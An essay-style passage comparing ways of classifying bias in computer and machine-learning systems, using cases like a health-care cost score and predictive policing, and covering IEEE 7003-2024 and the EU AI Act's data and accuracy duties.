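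The suggested repairs differ most for the health-care score. Under Danks and London's classification, the problem is that hospitals read a prediction of cost as a measure of need. When a bias can't be removed, they suggest, among other responses, that users compensate for it, for instance by not acting on the output alone. The hospital's doctors could already do this, but it made little difference. Suresh and Guttag's classification suggests changing the label, which removed most of the bias.

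Suresh and Guttag discuss almost the same problem as the policing loop under measurement bias. If a company inspects one group of factory workers more often, it will find more of their mistakes and may then inspect them even more. The fix is to change how the company or the police measure, since collecting more records in the same way would not help. Danks and London suggest adding an opposite bias later in the process when no one can make the data representative. Ensign and colleagues' filter for police records does this.

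Suresh and Guttag's scheme therefore gives the most precise guidance for these three systems. Dobbe and colleagues' list, which also separates measurement from optimisation, has much the same advantage. But such schemes are less general, because some biased systems don't learn from data. The MIT scheduler had no training data or labels, and the British nationality program copied its rules from an Act. Danks and London acknowledge that the more detailed categories can also overlap, as do Suresh and Guttag. Suresh and Guttag chose not to provide a table of problems and remedies because they think it would suggest that a complete set of solutions exists.

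NIST's categories are too broad for deciding whether a system needs a new label or a new sample. They are more useful for deciding who should help fix the bias, since a systemic cause may require a hospital to improve access to care while its supplier changes the score.

### Is machine learning especially prone to emergent bias?

None of the rival classifications has an exact equivalent of emergent bias. Transfer context bias and deployment bias cover part of it, but neither covers a system that goes out of date while the same people use it for the same purpose. The law professor Sonia Katyal, by contrast, considers emergent bias the most relevant of the 1996 kinds. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she writes that it "almost perfectly captures the risks inherent in machine learning", because preexisting and technical biases can merge and produce changing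 results.

One of Katyal's examples, taken from the writer Cathy O'Neil, shows how such a bias can persist. Kyle Behm, a student who had taken time off college for treatment of bipolar disorder, kept failing to get job interviews because of his answers to a personality test. A basketball team that turns down a future star will see him play for someone else and can correct its model. An employer that rejects a good applicant for a low-paid job will probably never find out, so it learns nothing from the mistake. This differs from the problem with the policing system, which learns too much from its own decisions.

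Katyal is right that learned systems are vulnerable to change, since their behaviour depends on data from a particular time and population. But her description of merging biases is broader than the 1996 definition, which requires a mismatch with new knowledge, users or values. The health-care score would have been biased on its first day of use, as would a language model that had learned a prejudice against a dialect. If "emergent" covers every bias that arises from a combination of causes, the label no longer gives anyone a reason to look for a change in the context of use.

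### Values that nobody intended

A different objection concerns embedded values. Moor's airline programmer decided how to list the flights, but nobody decides each of the numbers inside a learned system. The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. A system has an embedded value only if someone intended it to serve that value.
2. Training, and not a designer, determines how a learned system behaves.
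3. So nobody intended the values that its behaviour seems to express.
4. A learned system therefore has no embedded values.
5. A system without embedded values cannot be biased.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel defends something close to the first step in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). On his account, a technology embodies a value only if its designers intended it to serve that value and the design helps achieve it. A seat belt embodies safety because engineers made it to protect people and it does. The health-care score does not embody a preference for white patients, because nobody designed it to have one. This definition separates a technology's values from its side effects and makes it possible to check whether designers achieved what they intended.

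Moor used the idea more loosely, to include choices nobody made consciously. His usage is better for finding choices people overlooked, while van de Poel's is better for deciding what designers were trying to do. The first step is therefore true under one reasonable definition and false under another.

The second step is wrong on either definition because it leaves out what people decide before and after training. Whoever chose to predict patients' costs presumably wanted to know about costs, and developers post-train language models specifically to follow stated norms. Van de Poel himself thinks designers can embed values in AI systems, which he takes to include people and institutions as well as software. But he warns that a system that keeps learning may lose those values, so someone has to keep checking it.

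The fifth step fails even if the others are correct, because the 1996 definition doesn't mention intention. Stinson reads it as defining bias by outcomes, however they come about. This is slightly too simple, since the definition also depends on whether the system denies people something on unreasonable *grounds*. But the grounds are whatever the system uses to separate people, such as a surname or past spending, not the designer's motives.

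### Whether to build the system at all

All these classifications are meant to help people repair systems, which may distract them from asking whether a system should exist. Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, and Julia Powles gave this warning in their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that treating bias as a technical puzzle hides its social causes and that even a successful repair can do harm. For example, a company that makes face recognition work equally well on Black faces may give the police a better tool for watching Black people. They wanted people to ask first which systems should be built and who gets to decide.

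Stinson describes a case in which the question of whether to build a system matters more than any repair. In 2016 two researchers trained a program to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. One could call its bias preexisting, because convictions partly reflect whom the police suspect and whom the courts believe. But a more balanced set of photographs would only make a bad idea look more respectable. Stinson places the bias in the choice of problem, which comes before the first step in Suresh and Guttag's chain. However, Suresh and Guttag say that understanding where a harm arises can help people decide when not to use a system.

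Not using a system also has consequences, since police must still decide where to patrol and employers must still choose whom to interview. Powles and Nissenbaum's warning is most persuasive for systems that create a new power, such as identifying everyone in a crowd, because there may be no existing decision for the system to improve.

### Freedom from bias as a measure of quality

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021) begins its survey of the field with the 1996 paper's call to treat freedom from bias as a criterion of quality. It also describes a one-page statement of seven principles about algorithms, which the US and European policy committees of the ACM, a professional association for computing, published more than twenty years after the 1996 paper. The statement leaves developers to work out how to apply the principles.

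IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for considering bias throughout a system's life, including identifying the people the system affects, checking whether the data represent them, and watching for later changes. Developers record this work in a bias profile. They also define the uses for which the system is suitable, much as Friedman and Nissenbaum recommended in 1996. The standard doesn't set a maximum amount of bias, so a company can follow the process and still sell an unfair product.

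The European Union's AI Act requires some of these duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider what their data are supposed to measure, which could reveal problems with a label like the one in the health-care score. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs.

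This is much of what Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted, but the Act does not make freedom from bias a measure of quality in its own right. Accuracy is in the title of Article 15, and developers must state how accurate their systems are. Bias appears mainly as something to look for in data and feedback loops. A biased objective, like the rule for placing clinics, could be harder to challenge under these articles because the data may be good.

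The EU AI Act's duties were also slow to take effect. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, with another year for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Even good rules depend on someone checking the data. Developers can use European geographical data to build systems for flood defence or policing, but Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Accountability*, found only a few published audits of it. They estimate that about 92 per cent of the datasets in INSPIRE, the EU's shared collection, come from German sources. A developer who trains a model on this collection would need to test the model separately in other countries, though the German share doesn't prove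 that the collection is biased.
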